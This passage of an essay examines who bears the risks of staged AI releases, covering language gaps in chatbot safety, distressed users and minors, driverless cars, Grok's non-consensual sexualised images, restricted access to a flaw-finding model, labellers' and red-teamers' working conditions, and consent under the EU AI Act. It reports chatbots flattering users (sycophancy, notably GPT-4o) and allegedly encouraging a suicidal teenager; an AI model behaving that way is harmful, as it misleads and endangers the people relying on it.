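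The study shows that speakers of low-resource languages don't have to be less protected, but it doesn't show that Bengali speakers are well protected. Grok's failure rate in Bengali was still about twice the 6.6% overall rate of the worst GPT configuration. A company can close the gap between languages by being less careful in English, so anyone comparing companies needs the failure rate for each language as well as the gap.

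The two studies also measured different things. Savoldi and colleagues used ordinary requests and mostly open speech models, while Zhang and colleagues used deliberately difficult written prompts and closed models. People or machines translated the difficult prompts from English, so those prompts could miss a harm that arises only in Bengali-speaking society. In both studies, an unsafe reply does not always endanger the person who gets it. If a model helps someone plan a crime in Swahili, the victim may speak another language. The language gap affects users most directly when their requests concern harm they might do to themselves.

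A chatbot can also fail its user by agreeing too readily, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in April 2025. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six small models in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed, then checked which reply the model gave a higher probability. All six models favoured agreement more often in languages almost absent from their training than in well-resourced ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. The gap was no smaller on dangerous subjects such as drug use; in one model, it was 19.8 points on those subjects and 18.2 on neutral ones.

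These results warrant some caution because the models did not write their own replies, and their scores are averages over word fragments. Models split rare languages into more fragments, which may affect the scores as well as the behaviour. Still, two of the six models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, had almost no gap between well-resourced languages and the next tier, which includes Hindi and Tamil. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages. If they are right, a developer that wants to sell a chatbot in India can make it safer there by paying for such training.

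Filters that check messages could in principle make up for a model's weaknesses, but they have trouble with language too. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system separated them less accurately than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which is how many Indians type it. Two of the three authors work for a company called Tuteliq, and none of the five systems is a commercial product like OpenAI's own filters. Still, the study measured wrongly blocked messages, which tests of unsafe replies miss. One system blocked harmless messages most often and let harmful ones through most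 often in the same language, so making it stricter would block more harmless messages from the people it was supposed to protect.

### Minors and people in distress

Age and state of mind can matter as much as language. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these figures imply about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

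Outsiders have tested how chatbots respond to people in distress without involving anyone at risk. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. The test used single questions, whereas people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, and developers have since replaced the models. But a developer could have run the same test before release at little cost and with no risk to users.

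The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, four of them over deaths. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Complaints give one side's account, and they can't establish how often chatbots cause such harm or whether a particular death would have happened without a chatbot. But they describe a kind of harm that a developer's A/B test would probably miss, because it can develop over months and the person affected may never report it.

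OpenAI added most of its specific protections long after release. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT's release and a month after the Raine family sued. Days later it updated GPT-5's standard version to recognise distress better, eight weeks after that model's launch. Age prediction followed in January 2026. In May 2026, nearly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI began letting adults choose a trusted contact, whom it may notify if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of suicide. ChatGPT already had some safeguards before then, and OpenAI had for some time been sending sensitive GPT-5 conversations to a slower, more careful version. But these dates suggest that early users can spend years exposed to a risk that later users avoid, since a teenager who joined in 2023 could have finished school before parental controls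 existed.

OpenAI timed its test of advertisements better, because the safeguard it needed for minors was already in place. The company had started predicting users' ages three weeks earlier, and it excluded anyone it predicted to be under 18 from the test.

Each of these protections also works better for some people than for others. Parental controls require a parent to send an invitation and a teenager to accept it, so they do least for teenagers whose parents are absent or who don't trust their parents. A trusted contact doesn't help someone who has nobody to nominate. Age prediction requires neither a parent nor a contact, but it relies partly on how long an account has existed and how its owner uses it, so it probably has the least information when a teenager has just joined.

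### Why being left out early is no protection

Several of the products in the table were open only to adults at launch, so minors were not exposed to the earliest faults. But people missing from the first stage may later get a system that nobody has tested on people like them.

By the rule of three, a month without harm among a million users still allows a true rate of 3 in a million. Suppose that 5,000 of those users speak a particular low-resource language. If none of them came to harm either, the upper limit for that group is 3 divided by 5,000, or 6 in 10,000. In general,

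limit for a group = limit for everyone ÷ the group's share of the first users.

Here the share is 0.5%, so the group's limit is 200 times higher than the limit for all users. If two million speakers of the language have access after the wider release, a first stage in which no speakers were harmed is consistent with 1,200 of them being harmed every month. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, not a prediction. Smaller risks could also easily go unnoticed. If the system harmed 1 in 10,000 of the group each month, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 5,000 speakers was harmed.

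People who write in a language the developer's staff cannot read may also be less likely to report harm. If only one victim in ten reported it, the limit would rise to 6 in 1,000.

A small pilot includes just as few distressed users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, a pilot of 1,000 people would include one or two such users, and a group of a million would include about 1,500. Even if none of those 1,500 came to harm, the true rate of harm among such users could still be 1 in 500. The results of an adults-only pilot put no statistical limit on the risk to minors.

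Early users also shape the product that others get. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the default for people who newly connect their medical information to ChatGPT. Unless they have chosen otherwise, ChatGPT can now use that information when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions. OpenAI's justification was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. The feature was by then open to all US adults, but people who are especially worried about privacy were less likely to have connected their records, so the default may suit fewer of the people who connect later.

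A developer could bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000 by including more people from the group, but 30,000 of them, instead of 5,000, would have to use the system for a month without harm. This might be reasonable for speakers of a low-resource language, provided native speakers had tested the system first. For people at risk of suicide, it would mean exposing 30,000 of them to an uncertain hazard to measure it. It would be better to rely on tests like RAND's for as long as possible, widen access slowly, and pay clinicians to look for problems, though none of these would produce as tight a statistical limit.

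### Who can recover

Nobody seems to have measured how well different users recover from harm caused by an AI system, so this inequality is easier to illustrate than to prove. Suppose an agent mistakenly buys a $300 ticket that the seller will not refund. For someone on OpenAI's $500-a-month Pro plan, the loss is less than a month's subscription. For someone on a free plan, it might be money they needed for rent. If both users faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of the mistake, a developer comparing only their exposure and protection would find no difference between them.

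Developers have reason to release a model first to people who can absorb a loss, if that loss would be financial. But if a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication, they may suffer as much whichever plan they are on. So a developer needs to know how a fault would harm people before it can judge who is well placed to bear that harm.

Even a developer's fixes can reach users unequally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, to which some users had grown attached. It restored GPT-4o within five days, but only on paid plans. Some free users may have been better off without a familiar chatbot, but those who missed it couldn't get it back. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026.

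## Risks to people who never used the system, and to those paid to test it

Third parties cannot leave as easily as the free users who lost GPT-4o, who could close their accounts and try another chatbot. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car gets no ride from it, has accepted no terms of service and can avoid it only by staying off the road. Of everyone exposed to an AI system, people like her most resemble a host community, such as the one beside the Warren County landfill.

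A small first release protects third parties less reliably than it protects users. If a developer gives a system to only 1,000 people, only they face the risks of using it. But a single self-driving car can pass thousands of people in a day, and a single user of an image generator can make pictures of anyone whose photograph is online.

### Driverless cars on public roads

One night in March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road. The federal accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to documents that Fortune (2019) described. Uber did not need real traffic to learn that people cross outside crosswalks,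 so this is a poor example of a fault that only deployment could reveal.

Waymo's driverless cars, at least, have become much safer since then. The company runs a driverless taxi service in 15 US cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that involved an injury and a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result.

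Independent researchers have found much the same. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, because companies have to report far more than private motorists do. After this exclusion, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

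The benefit varied widely by city. Mile for mile, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, though this means little because the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles from there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers in the four cities averaged about four reported crashes per million miles, or about two over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would greatly change the result.

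A pedestrian can't learn much from these figures about other companies' cars. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. Even Waymo's average is based on past versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars and software change so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles already driven.

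### A repair that did not hold

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. In May 2026 its cars had trouble with construction zones. Regulators restricted the service, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

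On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, though it kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

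Staged release depends on repairs that work. Waymo found the fault, believed it had dealt with it and resumed service, but the fault came back. A regulator limited the danger by using its power to end the stage six days after the cars entered the closure. Chatbot users rarely have anyone with that power to protect them.

The good safety record was also weak evidence of safety on freeways. The insurers' institute had left freeways out of its comparison because Waymo ran no driverless trips on them during the study period. The people most exposed to this fault were road workers, who are too few to have much effect on an average.

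### Whether a lower average answers the pedestrian

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that lower total risk is not enough to make a driverless car acceptably safe. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, and they expect many people to object to it. They would therefore treat safety as a set of limits, including limits on total risk and on how much risk a system may shift onto particular groups.

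Waymo's figures are good evidence against that example as it stands, because injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes overall. But the same problem can arise for a smaller group. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 95 pedestrians and 5 road workers a year, and the driverless cars that replace them injure 8 pedestrians and 10 road workers. Total injuries fall by 82%, from 100 to 18, but the risk to road workers doubles, so they still have grounds for complaint.

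Whether people nearby are safer also depends on what each driverless mile replaces. If Waymo's cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, each of their miles still carries 18% of the risk of a human-driven mile. When a driverless mile replaces a human-driven one, people nearby are safer. When it replaces a bus ride, or the car is empty because its developer is testing it, that 18% is added to the risk from existing traffic. People on the road therefore gain overall only if more than 18% of driverless miles replace human-driven ones. This threshold is 7% for pedestrian injuries, and it would be 65% in San Francisco based on the insurers' count of all reportable crashes.

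A busy taxi service probably passes the lower thresholds easily, though Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis may draw passengers from public transport, which is much safer than any car. A fleet of empty test cars cannot pass them, however well the cars drive. Like the early cohort, pedestrians face extra risk during that stage so that other people, and perhaps they themselves, can be safer later, but unlike that cohort, they never agreed to it.

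Driverless cars can also injure people in unfamiliar ways, but if they lower a pedestrian's own risk, a few strange accidents among those that remain give her no good reason to prefer human drivers. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo's. The robotaxi braked but hit her, stopped, lost track of her position, and then pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath. Most drivers who had just hit someone would have got out to look. But an injury is no worse for being unfamiliar, and Koopman and Widen accept that people make every type of mistake in their list of robotaxi incidents.

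A bystander has a different complaint once she has been injured. A low average risk does not settle what a company owes someone it has injured, such as the woman under the Cruise car, because that is a question of liability. In *Highly Automated Vehicles & Discrimination Against Low-Income Persons*, Widen criticises laws that permit road testing without requiring companies to carry a reasonable level of insurance.

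Supporters of driverless cars point out that delaying them also harms third parties. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill. *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* puts US road deaths in 2021 at an estimated 42,915 and notes that Black people are close to 20% more likely than the average American to die in a crash.

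*The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities* found a similar pattern among pedestrians in Boston. From 2016 to 2023, a typical census tract where 80% of residents were people of colour had about 33 pedestrian crashes, compared with 21 in a tract where 29% were. If driverless cars reduced crashes by the same proportion everywhere, the first tract would avoid more crashes. People who object to testing the cars in poor neighbourhoods therefore have to consider that those neighbourhoods may have the most to lose from waiting.

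### What is known by neighbourhood

Even in San Francisco, which has probably had more driverless testing than any other American city, there is little evidence about who is affected by it. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for instance by stopping in front of an emergency vehicle. According to Koopman and Widen, 11 of them, or 15%, happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district downtown. No incident was definitively shown to have harmed anyone, but a fire engine that arrives late endangers people who may have been nowhere near a robotaxi.

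Fifteen per cent is a large share for such a small area, but the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. If 15% of the city's calls came from there, robotaxis would have obstructed crews no more often per call than elsewhere. Its residents would still have had more of the blocked fire engines, so the comparison shows that the burden was concentrated, but not why.

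*Exploring the Impact of Built Environment Factors on Robotaxi Crash Frequency*, a student project by Wang, Jiang and Jun, mapped crashes more broadly. The students used collision reports that companies had filed with the state from January 2019 to January 2025 to count crashes per square kilometre in each census block group, an area smaller than a tract. They then trained a statistical model to predict that count from 24 features of each area. Enclosed streets, where buildings block much of the view, predicted crashes best, followed by density of population and buildings. Racial composition had weak and inconsistent links with crashes. Areas with more homeless people had more crashes, but the relationship levelled off at higher numbers.

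This is modest evidence against a strong racial pattern in San Francisco, but it doesn't show whether the cars drive worse in some areas. The students had no figures for how far robotaxis drove in each neighbourhood, so a neighbourhood could have many crashes because many robotaxis passed through it.

Crash rates per mile and per resident both matter, because the first measures how safe the cars are and the second measures how much risk a neighbourhood bears. Suppose robotaxis crash once every 100,000 miles everywhere, and they drive a million miles a year in one neighbourhood of 10,000 people and 100,000 miles in another of the same size. The cars are equally safe in both, but the first neighbourhood has ten crashes a year and the second has one. If people in the first neighbourhood rarely take robotaxis, they bear the risk of journeys that mostly serve other people.

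San Francisco lacks the data to make this calculation. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report by the county's transport authority, counts 681 reported collisions in the city from July 2021 to mid-May 2025, but federal regulators do not publish their exact locations, and Waymo stopped disclosing its local trip numbers in 2025. The authority designed a five-stage permit system that would loosen limits on fleet size, hours, speed and area as a company's record improved, but it had to test the design on invented data. It also warned that companies "may not fully internalize the risks" their cars impose on other people. The city has little control over these companies because the state issues their permits.

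The choice of city looks more like Bullard's account of landfills, in that Waymo followed the path of least legal resistance. Understanding AI's *Waymo’s next five cities are all in red states* describes how the company started driverless testing in Miami and prepared to start in Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, while laws in New York, Boston and Washington, DC, held it back. Unlike a landfill, though, the testing brought its host cities a service that the cities with restrictive laws had to wait for. The article's author, who lives in Washington, thinks his own city is the loser.

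### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress the women in the photographs or put them in bikinis. The people depicted included celebrities, politicians, private individuals and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The count does not show how many of the adults had agreed to the images, but victims' accounts make clear that many had not.

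On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image tools in public posts to paying subscribers. Reducing the number of users would be a sensible first stage if they were the ones in danger, but the women in the photographs were as exposed as before to anyone willing to pay. About five days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. That restriction applied to the harmful act itself, so it could protect people regardless of who was using the tool.

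By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations the same month. They all acted after the images had spread, and X could not recall copies that people had saved.

No one needed a public release to learn about this fault. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and xAI, Grok's developer, could have tested for the fault in an afternoon by trying the same requests on pictures of consenting adults. Instead, the fault came to light by harming women who had never opened Grok.

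### Models that find flaws in software

Early access is usually a burden in a staged release, but it is an advantage when the model is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and did not make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

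There is a strong case for giving Mythos to partners first. Criminals could use it to find the same flaws, so releasing it to everyone at once would start a race that defenders might lose. The partners also maintain software that nearly everyone relies on. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a village clinic and a bank both get the repair without needing access to the model. A hospital with no security staff would gain little from having Mythos, and attackers who had it could do the hospital great harm.

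But a repair protects only those who install it, and publishing one helps attackers find the flaw. Suppose a software company releases a repair and attackers need ten days to work out what it fixed. A bank that installs it in three days is protected before then. A small hospital that takes 60 days, because it has one technician and cannot easily switch its machines off, is exposed for 50 days. Some of its equipment may be too old to receive repairs at all. Governments with little money have the same difficulty, and slow organisations can fall further behind as the partners find more flaws.

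Another gap is software that none of the selected organisations maintains. The launch partners Anthropic named were all American, and none was a hospital or a public authority. The early search could easily have missed programs that only hospitals use, or that a local supplier wrote for one country's tax office. If it did, their users would get no head start before attackers had similar models.

Limited access can make everyone safer than an open release would and still leave the poorest defenders with most of the remaining risk. Opening the model to everyone would make their position worse. Extending the search for security flaws to the software they use, and helping them install fixes before the next group gets the model, would help.

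### People paid to find or label the harm

Red-teamers and content labellers are in the early cohort because of their jobs, which move a risk from the public to the worker. Labellers, for example, have to read or look at material such as descriptions of abuse and mark what is harmful, so that developers can train models and filters to recognise and block it.

The best-known case is from Kenya. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had hired an outsourcing company, Sama, whose workers in Nairobi labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide to help make ChatGPT safer. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that this rate also covered its other costs. Four workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally and that they found the counselling hard to get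 or unhelpful. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

Many of those workers' neighbours would have wanted their jobs, which was also true in many communities that accepted landfills. But users worldwide got a more pleasant chatbot, while the people who had read the worst material were among the lowest paid in the enterprise. Kenya was not an isolated case. In 2025 Equidem, a labour rights organisation, published interviews with labellers and content moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, in which workers described depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Such interviews show that the harm occurs but not how often, since people who have suffered may be more willing to talk.

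Red-teaming adds a further strain because, while a labeller reads what somebody else has written, a red-teamer has to think of the abuse, play the person who wants it and keep going until the model produces it. Sachin Pendse and colleagues made this argument in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), comparing red-teamers with actors, therapists and conflict photographers. Those professions have developed ways to step out of a role or talk through a bad day with colleagues. The paper proposes that AI companies adopt similar practices but doesn't test whether they work for red-teamers.

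Testers' working conditions also affect the quality of the tests, particularly in languages other than English. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that native speakers attack models in their own languages, and it lists the safety of the people who label and grade the results among the problems developers must plan for. If developers recruit native speakers without planning for workers' safety, they will close the safety gap between English and other languages by giving more distressing work to people in poorer countries.

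Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, involved them in another way, through a public exercise. More than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tested language models for stereotypes in regional languages and got the models to produce more than 1,000, including biases about gender, ethnicity and where people come from within a country. A tester in California could have missed many of these even with a perfect translation, because recognising an insult to people from a particular province requires knowing what others say about that province.

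The exercise differed from the work in Nairobi in how participants were recruited and what they had to look at. Stereotypes can be hurtful, but few people would find an event about them as damaging as months of reading about child abuse, so volunteers cannot simply take over the labellers' job. The total of 1,000 cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, since participants were trying to make the models fail. But they did give developers a list of specific faults in languages that ordinary tests had largely ignored, before more speakers of those languages encountered them.

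## Whether people can consent to being exposed first

Consent can make it acceptable to expose someone to a risk, as when a patient agrees to surgery, but only if the person gives it under the right conditions. Few people would give equal weight to the consent of the volunteers in Singapore, who agreed to take part, and that of the labellers in Nairobi, who agreed to take the job.

### Four conditions for valid consent

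In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) take three requirements for consent from medical ethics: a person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose freely. They add that people can normally withdraw consent later. They are writing about the use of personal data, but the same requirements make sense for exposure to risk. An early user of an AI system should know and understand what could go wrong, have a real alternative and be able to stop using it.

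To obtain consent, AI companies rely mainly on beta labels, terms of service and opt-in programmes. Beta labels give the least information, since they mark a product as unfinished without describing how it might hurt users. Google kept the label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time many millions of people depended on the service. Terms of service contain more information, but companies write them largely to limit their own liability. Anthropic's call for volunteers for the Chrome pilot informed people much better because its warnings were specific.

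People may not understand information even when it is in front of them. In a 2016 study, the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all of them missed a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. An opt-in programme can at least check whether applicants understand what they are told. Readers could easily mistake the Chrome pilot's 11.2% attack success rate for their own chance of harm, so Anthropic could have asked applicants what the figure meant before admitting them.

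Whether someone has a real alternative depends on what happens if she refuses. A subscriber who declined Claude for Chrome kept everything she already had. A ChatGPT user who disliked the flattering GPT-4o could not keep the previous version, and an employee whose company leaves dots switched on may have to either use the agent or argue with her manager. Developers could partly solve this by keeping the old version available for a few months, though that costs money and may leave some people without useful fixes.

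Of the conditions for consent, software best meets the ability to withdraw, because a user can usually stop in a minute. But stopping does not recall an email that an agent has already sent. Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that removing one person's influence from a trained model is nearly impossible in practice, so if the developer trained on a user's conversations, she may still be contributing to later models after she leaves a pilot.

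A well-run opt-in programme can therefore meet all four conditions for the people who join it, but none for the people who email them.

### Agreeing to a risk that nobody knows

A developer cannot disclose a risk it has not discovered. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent depends on people's ability to foresee roughly what they are agreeing to, and that generative AI undermines that ability. For example, a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks cannot foresee everything a model might later say in her voice. If the same argument applied to early users, nobody could validly agree to try a new AI system, since the trial is partly meant to find out what the system does.

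It seems possible to consent to risks that nobody can yet foresee. Volunteers take new drugs before anyone knows how the human body will react, and most people think these volunteers can consent. The Common Rule requires researchers to warn subjects, where appropriate, that a treatment may carry such risks. Someone who agrees after this warning knows that she may face unknown risks, which is the most important fact about her position.

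A developer can also disclose how much it doesn't know. In the earlier example, 3,000 employees used the model for a month without harm. The company could tell volunteers that the monthly risk might still be as high as 1 in 1,000, even counting only harms its staff would have noticed and reported. It should also describe harms the staff could not have noticed, such as a dependence that takes a year to develop or a failure in a language none of them speaks.

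This kind of consent has limits. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of the drug TGN1412. They dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The volunteers had agreed to the unknown effects of a new drug, but it is hard to believe they had agreed to a schedule that left no time to learn from the first man's reaction. European guidance the next year recommended leaving enough time between the first few volunteers to see how each reacted. Similarly, an AI user who accepts unforeseen faults hasn't accepted faults that an afternoon of testing would have found.

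Consent to an uncertain risk is easier to defend when the possible loss is limited. A user who gives an agent a payment card with $200 on it knows the most she can lose through that card, but she has no comparable limit if she gives it her inbox. Her consent also gets out of date, because agreeing to try one version of a model does not cover every later update. A developer that relies on consent would need to ask again whenever the model changes substantially or someone discovers a new hazard.

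### The EU's rules for testing on people

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act require consent for some tests. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. It originally covered a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended it to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

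Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* states that participants must first receive "concise, clear, relevant, and understandable information" about the aims of the test, how long they will take part, their right to refuse or leave, how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. They also get a dated copy of their consent. The list includes "possible inconvenience" but not risk of harm, which is surprising because the Common Rule requires researchers to describe reasonably foreseeable risks.

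activeMind.legal's *Article 60* contains the other protections. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for six more. The company must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions, and it is liable for damage under existing law. After a serious incident, it must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. It must also appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but the article does not mention vulnerability due to poverty, distress or language. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

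A national authority has to approve each test. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can go ahead unless national law requires explicit permission. An overworked regulator could therefore approve a test by default, without reading the plan.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 61 has applied since the same date, but the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Until they do, a company that tests a recruitment system on volunteers seems to have stricter consent duties under the Act than one that starts selling it.

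A general chatbot release falls outside these articles for two reasons. First, whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends, and a chatbot for everyday questions usually has no high-risk purpose. But the law firm Freshfields notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company can't escape the classification just by adding a sentence to its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses.

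Second, Article 60 deals with testing before a system reaches the market. The definitions in *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) treat a system as placed on the market when a company first makes it available on that market. A company that offers a chatbot to subscribers has normally done this, and those subscribers are legally customers, even if the company calls the product a preview and learns a great deal from the first users.

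If the articles had applied to the Chrome pilot, Anthropic would have needed a regulator's approval and a closing date. Its subscribers would have gained less from the consent rules, since they had already volunteered. People who emailed those subscribers might have gained nothing, because the Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, and it is doubtful that emailing a participant counts.

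### Consent by a community

For risks that fall on everyone in an area, van de Poel replaced individual consent with approval by a legitimate public body. The United States and Canada handled such approval very differently when they looked for a place to bury used nuclear fuel.

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several possible sites for nuclear waste. By 1986 the department had narrowed the choice to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. The next year, before the department had finished comparing them, Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law offered the state $10 million a year before any waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards if it gave up its right to object. Nevada refused. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, the state's governor formally objected, but Congress could override him by a simple majority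 in each chamber. The House voted 306 to 117 to do so, and the Senate followed after a procedural vote of 60 to 39.

Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Congress. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion, and the repository has never opened.

Canada began its search for a place to build a repository for used nuclear fuel by asking for volunteers. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the country's nuclear power companies fund, opened the search in 2010 and promised to build only where it found a safe site and an "informed and willing" host, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository*. Twenty-two communities came forward to learn more. NWMO paid for them to hire their own experts, and under its rules a community could leave any time before it signed a final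 agreement. By 2019 two areas remained, both in Ontario.

In one of them, the township of Ignace negotiated an agreement worth about C$170 million over some 80 years. In April 2024, 77% of participants in a local vote were in favour, and the council then declared the town willing. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the First Nation in the area, agreed that November after its own decision process. NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada’s deep geological repository* (2024) announced the choice ten days later.

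NWMO sought agreement from more than one community, as the rival area shows. The municipality of South Bruce voted in favour by 51% to 49%, but Saugeen Ojibway Nation never decided whether it was willing, as Sarnia News Today's *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository* (2024) reported. Choosing South Bruce would have meant either waiting for the Nation's decision or going ahead without its agreement.

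Canada's process comes much closer to meeting the four conditions. The communities had years to learn, money for independent advice, the option of staying as they were and the right to withdraw. Wabigoon Lake also consented in stages, since NWMO describes the community's decision as support for moving to the next phase. But the right to withdraw ends long before the hazard does. Regulators still have to review the project, and NucNet gives 2040–2045 as the expected start of operations, so many of the people who will live with the waste were too young to vote or not yet born.

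The Canadian process didn't settle who counts as the community either, and whoever decides that can often determine whether the community consents. Ignace is about 40 km from the site, and Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is in its territory, went to court over its exclusion. The same problem arose in Nevada, where the county that contains Yucca Mountain was much friendlier to the project than the state was.

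Two cases can't prove that consent works better than compulsion, and Canada's repository is not built yet. Canada also took 14 years to choose a site, while AI developers release new models every few months, so they could not hold a referendum on each one. A community could more realistically consent to standing rules, such as which kinds of system a company may try there and when it must stop.

### When people accept because they need the money

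Ignace had about 1,200 residents and had lost most of its mining jobs decades earlier. Critics of voluntary siting argue that when a place like this accepts a hazard, its consent mainly shows how few alternatives it has. They say that because a rich suburb would never volunteer, relying on volunteers will keep sending hazards to poor places, as Bullard said the old process did, while the vote makes that result look fair.

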